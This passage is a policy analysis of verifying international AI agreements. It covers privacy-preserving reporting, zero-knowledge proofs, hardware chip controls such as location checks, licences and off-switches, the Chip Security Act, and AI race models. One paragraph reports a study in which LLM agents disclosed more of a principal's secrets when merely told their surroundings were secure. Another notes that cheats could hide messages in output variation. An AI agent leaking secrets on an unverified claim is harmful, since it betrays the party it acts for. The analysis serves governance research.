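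Exact re-runs raise the same difficulty. An AI model's output often varies slightly with how its owner has set up the machines, and a cheat could hide messages in this variation or blame it for a discrepancy. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a Verifier can remove this excuse by reproducing the output bit for bit, provided it knows the key details of the set-up. MIRI notes that those details can also identify the developer.

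### How small disclosures add up

B could try to protect itself by adding random noise to its weekly reports. Differential privacy is a way of measuring how much a noisy report can reveal. It compares two versions of the data that differ in one protected fact, such as whether a certain project ran that week. A reporting procedure *M* has a privacy loss of at most *ε* if, for any two such versions *D* and *D′* and any set of possible reports *R*,

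P(*M*(*D*) is in *R*) ≤ e^*ε* × P(*M*(*D′*) is in *R*)

The project's existence can then change the probability of any report by a factor of at most e^*ε*, so a report can change a reader's odds that the project exists by at most the same factor. At *ε* = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so a rival who thought there was a 1% chance that the project existed could raise that estimate to about 1.1% at most.

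If the same project can affect every report, the losses add up. After 52 weekly reports the total is 5.2, and e^5.2 is about 181, so in the worst case the rival's 1% could become 65%. With independent noise in each report, the rival would typically learn far less, because many reports would point to the wrong conclusion. But a state that has to plan for a hostile intelligence service may still base its decisions on the worst case.

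More noise would lower the ceiling but make the reports less useful to the secretariat. In the simplest method, the average size of the noise is the largest change the protected fact could make to the report, divided by *ε*. If each report gives the number of busy chips, hiding a project on 100 chips at *ε* = 0.1 requires noise averaging 1,000 chips. Keeping the loss for the whole year at 0.1 requires an average of 52,000. If B wants to hide a lawful military project on 10,000 chips, even a single report needs noise of about 100,000, which would also hide an illegal run on 10,000 chips. Differential privacy can therefore protect secrets much smaller than the violation the secretariat is looking for, but not secrets of the same size.

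Reports can reveal much more when no noise is added to them. *AuditLock* (2026), a paper on auditing artificial datasets, applies a classic result to show that someone who knows which records an audit covers can reconstruct the sensitive entries by making enough queries. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, find that small disclosures can also accumulate over many rounds of questioning when the final verdict is correct.

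Limiting the number of questions slows this leakage. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that reads private code inside a trusted execution environment and answers only true or false. Each answer conveys at most one bit, and the question budget caps leakage at about 80 bits a session. Weekly sessions could leak about 4,160 bits (520 bytes) a year, which is far too little to copy a model but could reveal to a rival which of several thousand sites do military work.

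### What zero-knowledge proofs leave exposed

A zero-knowledge proof needs no noise, because the secretariat sees none of the underlying data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) groups existing systems by what they prove. Some prove that a particular model produced a given output. Others prove that a developer carried out each step of a training run on data it had committed to beforehand, or that the training had some property, such as including the noise that differential privacy requires.

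A developer might use such methods to show that its training compute stayed below a threshold or that it didn't use a banned dataset. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), these proofs need more research before regulators can rely on them for AI chips. Trusted execution environments are also better suited to checking a single chip than a full frontier training run.

Even a perfect proof reveals the statement it proves. B learns more from a proof that A's run used less than 10^25 operations than from a proof that it stayed below the treaty's threshold of 10^26. A proof's technical parameters, such as its size, can also reveal information. *VeriRouter* (2026), which describes a system for proving that an AI service chose a model according to its stated policy, offers two remedies for leaks through proof size. The service can use one fixed size, which takes more computing,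 or a few standard sizes, which leak a little information. The cryptographic guarantee does not cover clues from outside the proof, such as when it arrives.

Some checks also depend on something no calculation can supply, such as an expert's judgement or a laboratory experiment. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no general method can keep the data secret in such cases. One of their examples is a company that wants to convince a buyer that it has a molecule with certain properties, without revealing the structure. The buyer could run the tests itself, but it would need a sample, which would reveal the structure.

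The proof uses an enormous table of random results, with a row for each possible molecule and a column for each test. An honest company knows a row that contains only passes. A cheat can pick any row, pretend that it contains only passes, and send the buyer exactly the messages an honest company would send if this were true. The buyer can catch the cheat only by looking up results in that row, which requires knowing which molecule the row stands for. So a buyer who can reliably catch cheats will also learn an honest company's secret. The result rules out a private method that works for every check of this sort, but particular checks may still have private solutions.

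Chiesa and colleagues also describe a workaround. If the laboratory signs each test result, the company can prove in zero knowledge that it holds the right signed results, without showing the buyer the molecule. The laboratory still sees the molecule, and both sides have to trust it to sign only genuine results and guard its signing key. If A and B used this method to check whether a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen, they would need experts whom both governments trusted with the questions and the answers.

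### Intermediaries

Coe and Vaynman accept that a trusted third party would in principle remove the conflict between transparency and security. It could have full access to state B and tell state A only whether B complies. In practice, A must believe that the third party will report a violation, and B must believe that A's spies have not penetrated it, which is difficult after what happened in Iraq.

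Human auditors also remember what they see. Baker and colleagues mention the possibility of physically isolating volunteers who do this work. The parties could instead use AI auditors and wipe their memory afterwards. But more capable AI auditors may need to rely on a model run by an outside company. In one version of *Agentic Witnessing*, the auditor sends requests to a large commercial model, so the owner of the code has to trust the company that runs the model.

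An AI agent acting for B would also have to judge when it is safe to share B's secrets. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) reports a test of ten models that were given a written claim that their surroundings were secure, either alone or with a valid attestation. With the attestation, seven models disclosed more and three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than doubled its disclosure, while GPT-4o disclosed less. GPT-5.2 responded almost as strongly to the written claim alone as it did with the attestation, so a rival could have obtained much of the same information by lying. The newest of these models date from early 2026, and later ones may judge better.

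Even a secure intermediary must disclose something, if only its verdict. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) proposes that the data owner should be able to inspect every disclosure, and that the operator should be unable to hide or alter one without detection. The owner could then hold the operator to account, but couldn't make leaked information secret again.

### Daley's feedback loop

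Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. Fear of spying leads B to restrict the data it hands over, which leaves A with more doubt. How much doubt is acceptable is a political question, so politicians and officials in A whose support the agreement needs can use the doubt to demand stricter verification. Stricter verification means more access, which gives B more reason to fear spying. Better AI analysis speeds up this cycle, because programs that find a hidden training run in the records can also find B's other secrets there.

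Better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Suppose that A could ask for 100 kinds of record. At first, A needs at least 60 to be sure of B's compliance, and B can safely hand over up to 70. With better analysis, A needs only 40, but B can now safely hand over only 30, so no agreement is possible. If B's safe limit had fallen to 50 instead, there would be as much room for agreement as before. Whether better monitoring leaves less room for agreement depends on which number falls more, and Daley gives no figures for this.

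His remedy is what he calls filterability. The parties should be able to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else by technical means as well as by rules, because a promise from inspectors to ignore what they happen to see would not be enough. The inspected state should also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Before the agreement starts, a technical body would specify what each monitoring method can reveal, then test how much a rival could learn by asking repeatedly or combining the answers with other data.

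Daley cites work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks. He warns that this does not show that a whole regime facing a hostile state could filter them out, and he calls it conjecture whether monitoring of frontier computing could do so. B would still have to worry about what A's intelligence services learn elsewhere, which the agreement cannot control.

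### Managed access and the hopeful view

Harack and colleagues agree that the conflict between transparency and security is the central political challenge for some AI agreements, but past agreements make them more hopeful. States have often pooled resources, as in the European Coal and Steel Community, and the shared institution usually gave members enough information to see that nobody was misusing those resources. An AI project on this model would be verifiable today. Agreements to share knowledge or chips are about as verifiable as earlier deals on civilian nuclear energy, and carry the same risk that the recipient misuses what it gets. The new difficulty is verifying compliance with rules on what data centres compute.

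Even there, inspecting computers can expose less than inspecting palaces. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the report by Harack and colleagues, points out that an inspector standing next to a computer learns almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. An inspector in one of Saddam's palaces would inevitably have seen the guards, but A and B can choose what the tools in a data centre report. Harack and colleagues propose verification hardware with a single narrow purpose and a data centre, checked by both sides, for confidential tests. Recent Nvidia chips already allow confidential checks on a small scale for less sensitive work, but protecting state secrets would take substantial investment. Harack and colleagues also advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where they can.

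When inspectors must enter a facility, states can use managed access, agreeing on restrictions that protect unrelated secrets, such as covering certain equipment or limiting where inspectors may go. Interviews need similar limits. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to question a facility's staff. Baker and colleagues suggest that an office in the inspected country could hire citizens of other countries to conduct such interviews.

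*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could do the same for data. Devices on a data centre's cables compute a hash, a short code that identifies data without revealing it, for everything that enters or leaves. The owner sends an item itself only if an auditor challenges it, and then only to a facility that can check it confidentially. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* adds that the two sides should agree beforehand on a series of steps that disclose progressively more and end with a finding of either technical error or deliberate cheating.

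The owner could also use these protections to conceal a violation, since they can hide unlawful activity as well as lawful secrets. The American negotiators of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations from the narrower inspections, and they accepted the same risk because they expected to detect enough of the rest.

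## Controls built into AI chips

States could rely less on visiting inspectors if AI chips handled some verification and enforcement. Built-in controls could help prove a chip's location, block an unapproved training run, or shut the chip down. Supporters find them most attractive where inspectors are scarce. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the American bureau that enforces export controls has very few resources to stop chip smuggling, and a single smuggled shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000. But the controls may also give whoever holds a chip's permissions the power to shut it down, which inspectors lack because they can only report on a machine.

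### Location checks

No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that whatever sent it is nearby. In the method Transformer describes, a trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with its private key, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

If the round trip takes *t* seconds and *c* is the speed of light, the chip is at most *c* × *t* / 2 from the landmark server. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia and the server is in Singapore. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen, where reporters found vendors openly selling restricted Nvidia chips, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Real networks are slower than this limit, and the owner can delay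 a reply but can't speed it up, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but never nearer.

The chip holds the only secret key in this exchange, and the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. An attacker who extracts the secret key could answer from a machine close to the server while the chip is elsewhere. A late or missing reply shows only that the check failed. Someone may have smuggled the chip, switched it off or connected it to a congested network.

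In the mildest version, someone then asks the chip's owner for an explanation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) also describes a stricter version, in which the chip contacts the landmark and restricts itself if it cannot confirm that it is in an allowed location. The landmark's owner could then shut down a particular chip by ignoring its messages. Anonymous messages would make it harder to single out one chip, but the landmark's owner could refuse to answer any chip that didn't identify itself. A chip that accepted landmarks run by several states would depend less on any one state.

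### Licences that expire

A licence permits a chip to do certain work for a limited time. The chip's owner requests one from a licensing authority, which signs it with its private key. The chip checks the signature with a public key stored inside it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call this offline licensing in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. The chip does not need a permanent connection, because the owner can bring it a new licence on a storage device.

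The authority could be a regulator, a company or a group of states. It might require a licence only for training runs above a threshold. If a renewal does not arrive, the chip stops the restricted work when its licensed time runs out. If the licence requirement covered more uses, the chip might then be limited to what Petrie and colleagues call a baseline ruleset, a short list of uses that are always allowed, such as calculations on a small group of chips.

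### Off-switches

The owner of an AI chip controls its cables and can block a remote command to shut it down. Petrie and colleagues therefore consider an expiring licence the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely. If the authority refuses to renew the licence, the chip stops when the licence expires, without having to receive a command.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block controls an essential function, such as addition or data routing. The block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to the authority, usually through the owner. The authority signs the number to create a licence. The block then checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations. Each operation uses one unit, and when the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the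 chip. Nobody can reuse an old licence, because the next request contains a different number.

The authority keeps the private key, and the blocks contain only the public key, so taking a chip apart reveals no secret. A block needs about 40,000 transistors. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100.

### Lost messages and stolen keys

The system also stops honest owners when their renewals fail to arrive. Petrie suggests licences that last several days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. A licence for seven days of full use would let an honest owner keep working through a network failure of up to a week, but it would also let a dishonest owner keep running for up to a week after the authority decided to stop them. That delay would matter little for the 116-day training run in the earlier example, but the four-day run that becomes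 possible after three years of threefold annual progress could finish before the licence expired.

Longer licences don't help after a power cut, because the allowance in Petrie's blocks resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. A data centre that lost its electricity and network connection at the same time could not restart until new licences arrived.

Petrie also considers what would happen if the authority's own key were destroyed or stolen. If someone destroyed every copy, all the chips that depended on it would stop for good. Backups in several places guard against this, but they give thieves more places to try. A thief could issue unlimited licences, and nobody could withdraw the stolen key from chips already sold, because Petrie's design builds the matching public key into the circuit so that no one can replace it. He suggests using different keys for different batches, which would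 limit the damage to some of the chips.

The authority would also have to use its key constantly. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. A key is safest in a vault with no network connection, but it would be hard to sign that many licences from one.

### One flaw in every chip

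A thousand blocks make physical tampering very difficult. An attacker who could disable each block without damaging the chip 99% of the time would manage to disable all 1,000 on about 0.004% of chips (0.99^1000). But this assumes that the attempts are independent. A mistake in the shared design could open every block at once, on every chip of that model. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs, including some that use no cryptography.

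A flaw could also let an outsider spy on honest users or stop their work. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this danger in their own proposal, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which would route everything entering or leaving the AI chip through a second processor. They want to keep this processor simple, publish its design and fix mistakes by updating its firmware, the built-in software that runs it. But the same updates could carry harmful software to every chip. Ruling out updates would remove that risk but make any mistake permanent.

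Someone might also introduce a flaw on purpose. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) recall the suspicion that America's National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They propose that an international body test a random sample of finished chips. Testing one chip in 1,000 would give a 63% chance of picking at least one altered chip if 1,000 had been altered, but only a 1% chance if ten had. Ten chips are far too few to train a leading model, though they note that one altered chip might be enough to extract a finished model from the protected system.

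### The Clipper chip

The United States government tried to build police access into a chip in April 1993, when it announced Clipper, an encryption chip for telephones designed by the NSA. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies would each keep half of it. During a call, the chip sent a short block of data from which police holding both halves could recover the key to the conversation. This was an early form of shared control, because neither agency could listen in by itself.

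In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the receiving chip checked this block with a code of only 16 bits, so about one random block in 65,000 would pass. A user could try random blocks until one worked, then make an encrypted call that the police could not decrypt. This method helped users escape surveillance but gave outsiders no way to listen. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law is therefore mistaken when it says, in *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*, that the flaw allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor.

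The designers of a national standard had missed this small mistake. The project also failed commercially. The Center reports that only one commercial phone ever used the chip and that political support disappeared, and by 1996 the government had given up on it. Customers could choose other encryption for which the government held no keys. Buyers of advanced AI chips have fewer alternatives, so they might have to accept a control that telephone customers could refuse.

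### The telephone intrusion of 2024

Since 1994, American law has required telephone companies to build their networks so that police can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024 the government found that hackers had broken into several of these companies. It linked the hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, to China, which denied involvement. American agencies said in November that the hackers had stolen call records and intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the hackers had also copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders.

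The agencies' statements show that the hackers reached wiretap data, but not that they got in through the wiretap systems. Critics of built-in access often cite this case as proof that access built for the police will also let in spies, but the statements don't establish that, and telephone companies would hold call records even without a wiretap law. The distinctive damage came from the exposure of wiretap requests, which can reveal whom the authorities are watching. A foreign intelligence service could use them to find out which of its agents were under suspicion. A central register of AI chips and their users would attract the same kind of attacker.

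### The H20 dispute

A government that can give orders to the company running a system may not need to break into it. China raised this concern in July 2025 over Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The American government had blocked sales of the chip in April and agreed in mid-July to allow them again. Transformer reported that the White House's AI plan, published that month, called for exploring the use of location features on advanced chips. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claims by American experts that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature.

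The regulator published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied the accusation, and in early August its chief security officer summed up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." He argued that such features would help hackers.

China also wanted its companies to use Chinese chips, which gave it a reason to make the accusation whether or not it was true. But Nvidia's denial could not remove the worry, because it covered only the chips Nvidia had made so far and could not bind Congress. Chinese buyers still had to consider what an American law might later force Nvidia to do, and American buyers of Chinese chips would have the same problem.

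### The Chip Security Act

Congress came close to passing a tracking law in 2026. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contained the act. The Trump administration had discussed the export measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. According to Eastland's unnamed sources, the final version of the defence bill was to include the act with few changes. Congress had not yet passed that version in early December.

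The bill's Republican sponsor set out a detailed version in June (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). It would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips for data centres have a mechanism that can verify whether someone has illegally diverted them. An August 2025 version required a mechanism "that permits location verification" (House Rules Committee, 2025). The June version would also accept inspections or company statements.

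Under Huizenga's text, the department could require a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after allowing reasonable time for repairs. The failed check would not stop the chip from working. The department could also keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip that the act covers. These provisions would not apply to chips inside the United States.

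The bill's supporters and opponents disagree about whether it would lead to kill switches. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, quotes Nvidia's slogan with approval and claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The June text is weaker, providing only that nothing in it may be construed to *direct* the department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch. That supports the claim that the bill doesn't require a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid the department from requiring one under another law, or Nvidia from installing one.

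The June text would also allow stronger mechanisms later. After two years, and then annually for three more, the department would study possible improvements, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. It could then require those it considered appropriate, giving priority to reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether this power would cover a kill switch.

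Supporters of location checks point out that a server that receives only a signed reply cannot read the chip's data or give it commands, so the check is not a backdoor in the usual sense. The remaining risk is in the software that runs the check, because a flaw or a harmful update could let it do more than report a location. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law separately argues that such checks would be unreliable and ineffective at scale.

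Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can already do some of this work. Installing it was optional when Nvidia first described it in late 2025, but about a year later the company made it compulsory for some cloud providers abroad. This is consistent with Nvidia's refusal of kill switches, because tracking a chip is different from stopping it. But company policy can change. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that when Nvidia announced the requirement, it also signalled that it was open to government limits on exporting such chips to American adversaries, after long resisting tighter controls.

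### From location to use

Some Chinese companies get around the export controls by renting time on Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Even a perfect location check would miss this common workaround, because the chips are where they are supposed to be. The Standard describes a separate proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals. The department had already issued a rule in November 2026 that Eastland calls a first step towards keeping Chinese companies away from clusters large enough to train advanced models.

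To enforce rules like these, someone has to know who is using the chips and roughly what for. A programme to catch smugglers could therefore grow into one that monitors customers, with a sensible reason for each step. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless use of chip controls could increase government surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. They also suggest that chip companies could use the controls to enforce their own terms of service, for example against customers who train AI on cheaper gaming chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes much further and presents licensing and related controls as groundwork for a global "pause button" on AI. A customer who accepts a control for one of these purposes cannot be sure that it won't later be used for another.

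Petrie and colleagues replied in their 2024 report that the controls would go into data-centre chips, not personal devices, so they would be of limited use against ordinary political activity. They added that a determined government could achieve much the same without them, by allowing only licensed cloud companies to buy powerful chips and making those companies watch their customers.

The second reply is true but leaves out how much effort control takes. A government that relied on cloud companies would need their cooperation, and some might object or go to court. If the rules were built into the chips, whoever set them could exert great power over how the chips are used "very cheaply", as Petrie and colleagues themselves wrote a year later.

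### Open designs and rules on the device

Petrie, Aarne and their co-authors developed the most detailed plan for preventing such abuse, based on proposed devices called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each device would contain an AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed case that erases its secrets if anyone opens it. The guarantee processor could sign a statement that a training run stayed below a threshold, without revealing how far below. It could also block work that broke agreed rules.

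Anyone could examine the design. If two rival blocs still distrusted it, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each could supply its own guarantee processor and that the device could lock whenever the two processors' outputs differed. A hidden flaw in one processor would then be useless without a matching flaw in the other. Both processors would still need a protective case that both sides trusted, perhaps one bloc's case inside the other's.

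David Dalrymple, who had the original idea, hoped the chips could check every rule themselves, without any authority needing to know what a chip was doing, where it was or who owned it. The first rules would also limit all later ones, so no future update could force chips to report to a government.

By 2025 Petrie and colleagues had concluded that much of this was probably not feasible, at least in early versions. A permanent layer of firmware would have to recognise a "backdoor" or "kill switch" in any future update, and nobody can yet define those terms precisely enough. A chip also cannot detect its user's intentions. For example, a program that searches for security holes does the same calculations whether the user plans to repair them or exploit them. Early devices would probably also need occasional inspections, which require a register of owners and locations. The plan therefore cannot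 yet guarantee the privacy that made it attractive, and its safety depends heavily on who controls the updates.

### Does shared control prevent abuse?

FlexHEG devices would accept an update only if several parties had signed it. Petrie recommends the same protection for the keys to his off-switch. Suppose *n* parties each hold a key and an approval needs *k* signatures. A thief must steal *k* keys to forge an approval. To block one, *n* − *k* + 1 parties must refuse to sign. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so any change that makes theft harder makes obstruction easier. With five parties, the choices include these:

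| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals that block approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Shared control can still be much safer than a single key. If each of five keys has an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that three or more are stolen is about 0.12%. The chance that three or more parties refuse is the same if each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. But governments often act together. If three of the five are close allies, pressure from one may be enough to make all three refuse.

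With two rivals, A and B, a rule can require either one signature or both. If one is enough, A can approve whatever its own chips do. If both are required, B can stop A's chips by refusing to sign.

Aarne and Petrie examine a system in which each set of rules expires after, say, three months and all the approving states must sign the next one. If they can't agree, every chip locks. A state that had secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign. A state that had found a flaw could also use its veto to stop the others from repairing it.

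Aarne and Petrie propose letting some of the approvers extend the old rules when talks fail. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Chips could attest to which version they were running, but a state could claim to have lost the chips it didn't want to show. Another possible remedy is to keep each state's signing key in a device that won't sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

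Majority voting would remove the single veto, but a majority could approve rules that slow a type of chip used mainly by one rival. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason.

A baseline ruleset would limit the harm from all these disputes, because small clusters and approved models could keep running whatever the states decided. Advanced research would still stop whenever the full rules expired. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights, but consider it technically very challenging at first. If it had a loophole, owners could not be forced to install a correction.

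Shared control also does little to protect people who hold none of the keys. If all the approving governments agreed to deny licences to a dissident group, or to make chips report its members' activities, every signature would be valid. Petrie and his co-authors want national laws or even constitutions to rule out such uses, and they expect that states with different interests would agree only on real threats to security. That expectation is reasonable for rules that would favour one state over another, but less so for rules that let each government watch its own citizens, since rivals may want the same power.

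Petrie and colleagues suggest a more modest arrangement as the closest practical approach to Dalrymple's idea. The chips would produce evidence for others to check, but they would not accept forced updates and would enforce only rules their owners had chosen. Nobody could then use them as a remote off-switch. A government could still order an owner to hand over the evidence, but the owner would know about the order and could refuse or challenge it. However, the chips would not stop a violation, and owners could leave known flaws unrepaired.

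### Buyers who go elsewhere

Opponents of chip controls also argue that customers will buy from someone else. Suppose a buyer expects to use its chips for five years and thinks there is a 10% chance each year that a foreign government will have them permanently switched off. If any shutdown would come at the start of a year, the buyer can expect to get about 74% of the work the chips could otherwise do. A rival's chip that did 80% as much work for the same price, with no such risk, would be the better choice. If the buyer put the risk at 2% a year, it could expect about 94% and would stay with the original supplier.

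These figures are invented, but they show that the effect depends on what buyers believe could happen later. A location check that cannot disable the chip should drive away fewer buyers than a licence would, unless they see the check as a first step towards a licence. Buyers may also object to the cost of complying or to having their names in an American register.

The CAIS Action Fund replies that location checks would increase sales, because without them the government must either restrict exports broadly, which sends customers to Chinese suppliers, or approve more exports and accept smuggling. This argument is convincing for countries that could not otherwise buy the chips, but less so for those that can already buy them without the checks.

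Sales in China offer little evidence of how many buyers leave for fear of hidden controls. The Standard reports that Nvidia's sales to Chinese data centres were close to zero by August 2026, but the United States had banned the sale of the best chips to China, and China had discouraged its companies from buying others.

Huizenga's text includes a waiver to address this risk. The Commerce Department would compare American and foreign chips every year. It could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its other export powers could not deal with the volume of foreign chips outside the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. By the time a waiver took effect, many buyers would already have chips that no American register covered.

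## How disclosure can mislead and speed up a race

Suppose the inspectors and the chips let A and B each learn exactly how far the other has got with AI, without either losing a secret it wanted to keep. This knowledge can still make a disaster more likely, because it changes how much risk each side will take to win. If A and B can choose what to reveal, even a report that contains only true statements can mislead by leaving things out.

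### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, which stands for its skill, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

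A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the example below, teams A and B have an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 2.

If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose complete safety. Each expects to win half the time. A team that cut its safety by a small amount *d* would raise its chance of winning by about *d*/2. But it would also add a risk of *d* in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, and this expected loss of *d*/2 cancels the gain.

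If each team knows only its own capability, each chooses a safety level of half that capability. To see why, suppose team B follows this rule. B's score is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so team A wins with probability *x* − *s* if it has capability *x* and chooses safety *s*. A's expected payoff is *s*(*x* − *s*), which is highest when *s* = *x*/2, so weak teams take the most risk.

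If both teams know both capabilities, the risk of disaster depends on the gap between them. B gets nothing from A's success, so it would give up all its precautions for a chance of winning. If A's capability is 1.5 and B's is 1.4, B could score 1.4 without precautions. To match that score, A has to cut its safety level to 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. If B's capability is 0.3, A can take every precaution and still win.

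| Capabilities of A and B | Risk if neither knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 0% | 25% | 90% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When teams know each other's capabilities, a lopsided race becomes safe but a close one becomes far more dangerous. On average, this knowledge does more harm than good here, because two teams can be close at any level of skill. When each team knows only its own capability, a very risky winner is rarer, because that happens only if both teams are weak.

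Disclosure can sometimes lower the risk. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities lie between 0 and 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 56% risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both teams know both capabilities. The risk is still lowest when neither team knows either capability, including its own. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to that condition because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers have learned more since then, and no policy could make them forget it.

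### How much a small lead matters

The 90% figure depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this with a probability. If A's score is *k*<sub>A</sub> and B's is *k*<sub>B</sub>,

P(A wins) = e^(*m* *k*<sub>A</sub>) / (e^(*m* *k*<sub>A</sub>) + e^(*m* *k*<sub>B</sub>))

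where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives A a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared the same three information settings for a race between two states. They found that a more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises a state's chance of winning by more. They also found that a race in which neither state knows anyone's capabilities, including its own, is never riskier than one in which each state knows only its own.

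Whether public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge depends on *m*. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9 and capabilities lie between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge is riskier when *m* is above about 6 and safer when it is below that. As *m* falls, two rivals who know they are close can see that cutting corners no longer helps much, so they quickly restore their precautions. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly, and the weak ones keep taking risks they might have avoided had they known how far ahead the rival was.

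In this example, public knowledge also adds little danger at the other extreme, where the better score always wins. The formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* give a risk of about 49% there in both settings. The settings differ most clearly when capability varies more widely, as in the table.

Both models also assume at first that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter too, the risk of disaster rose in all three settings. Each state still bears all of the lost speed from its own precautions, but it now shares more of the benefit with its rival, so it takes fewer of them.

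To apply these results to AI, one has to estimate *m*, which Emery-Xu and colleagues admit is difficult. They expect *m* to be low early in a field's history, when nobody knows which ideas will work, and high when a new technology is the next version of an existing one. If more chips reliably produce better models, *m* is probably high. An inventory showing that A and B have almost equal numbers of chips could then lead both to cut corners, while one showing a wide gap could make them less likely to do so. Neither model includes the possibility that the state that learns it is behind might attack instead.

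### Missiles and satellites

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with the Cold War missile race. In October 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States built its own as fast as it could. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race.

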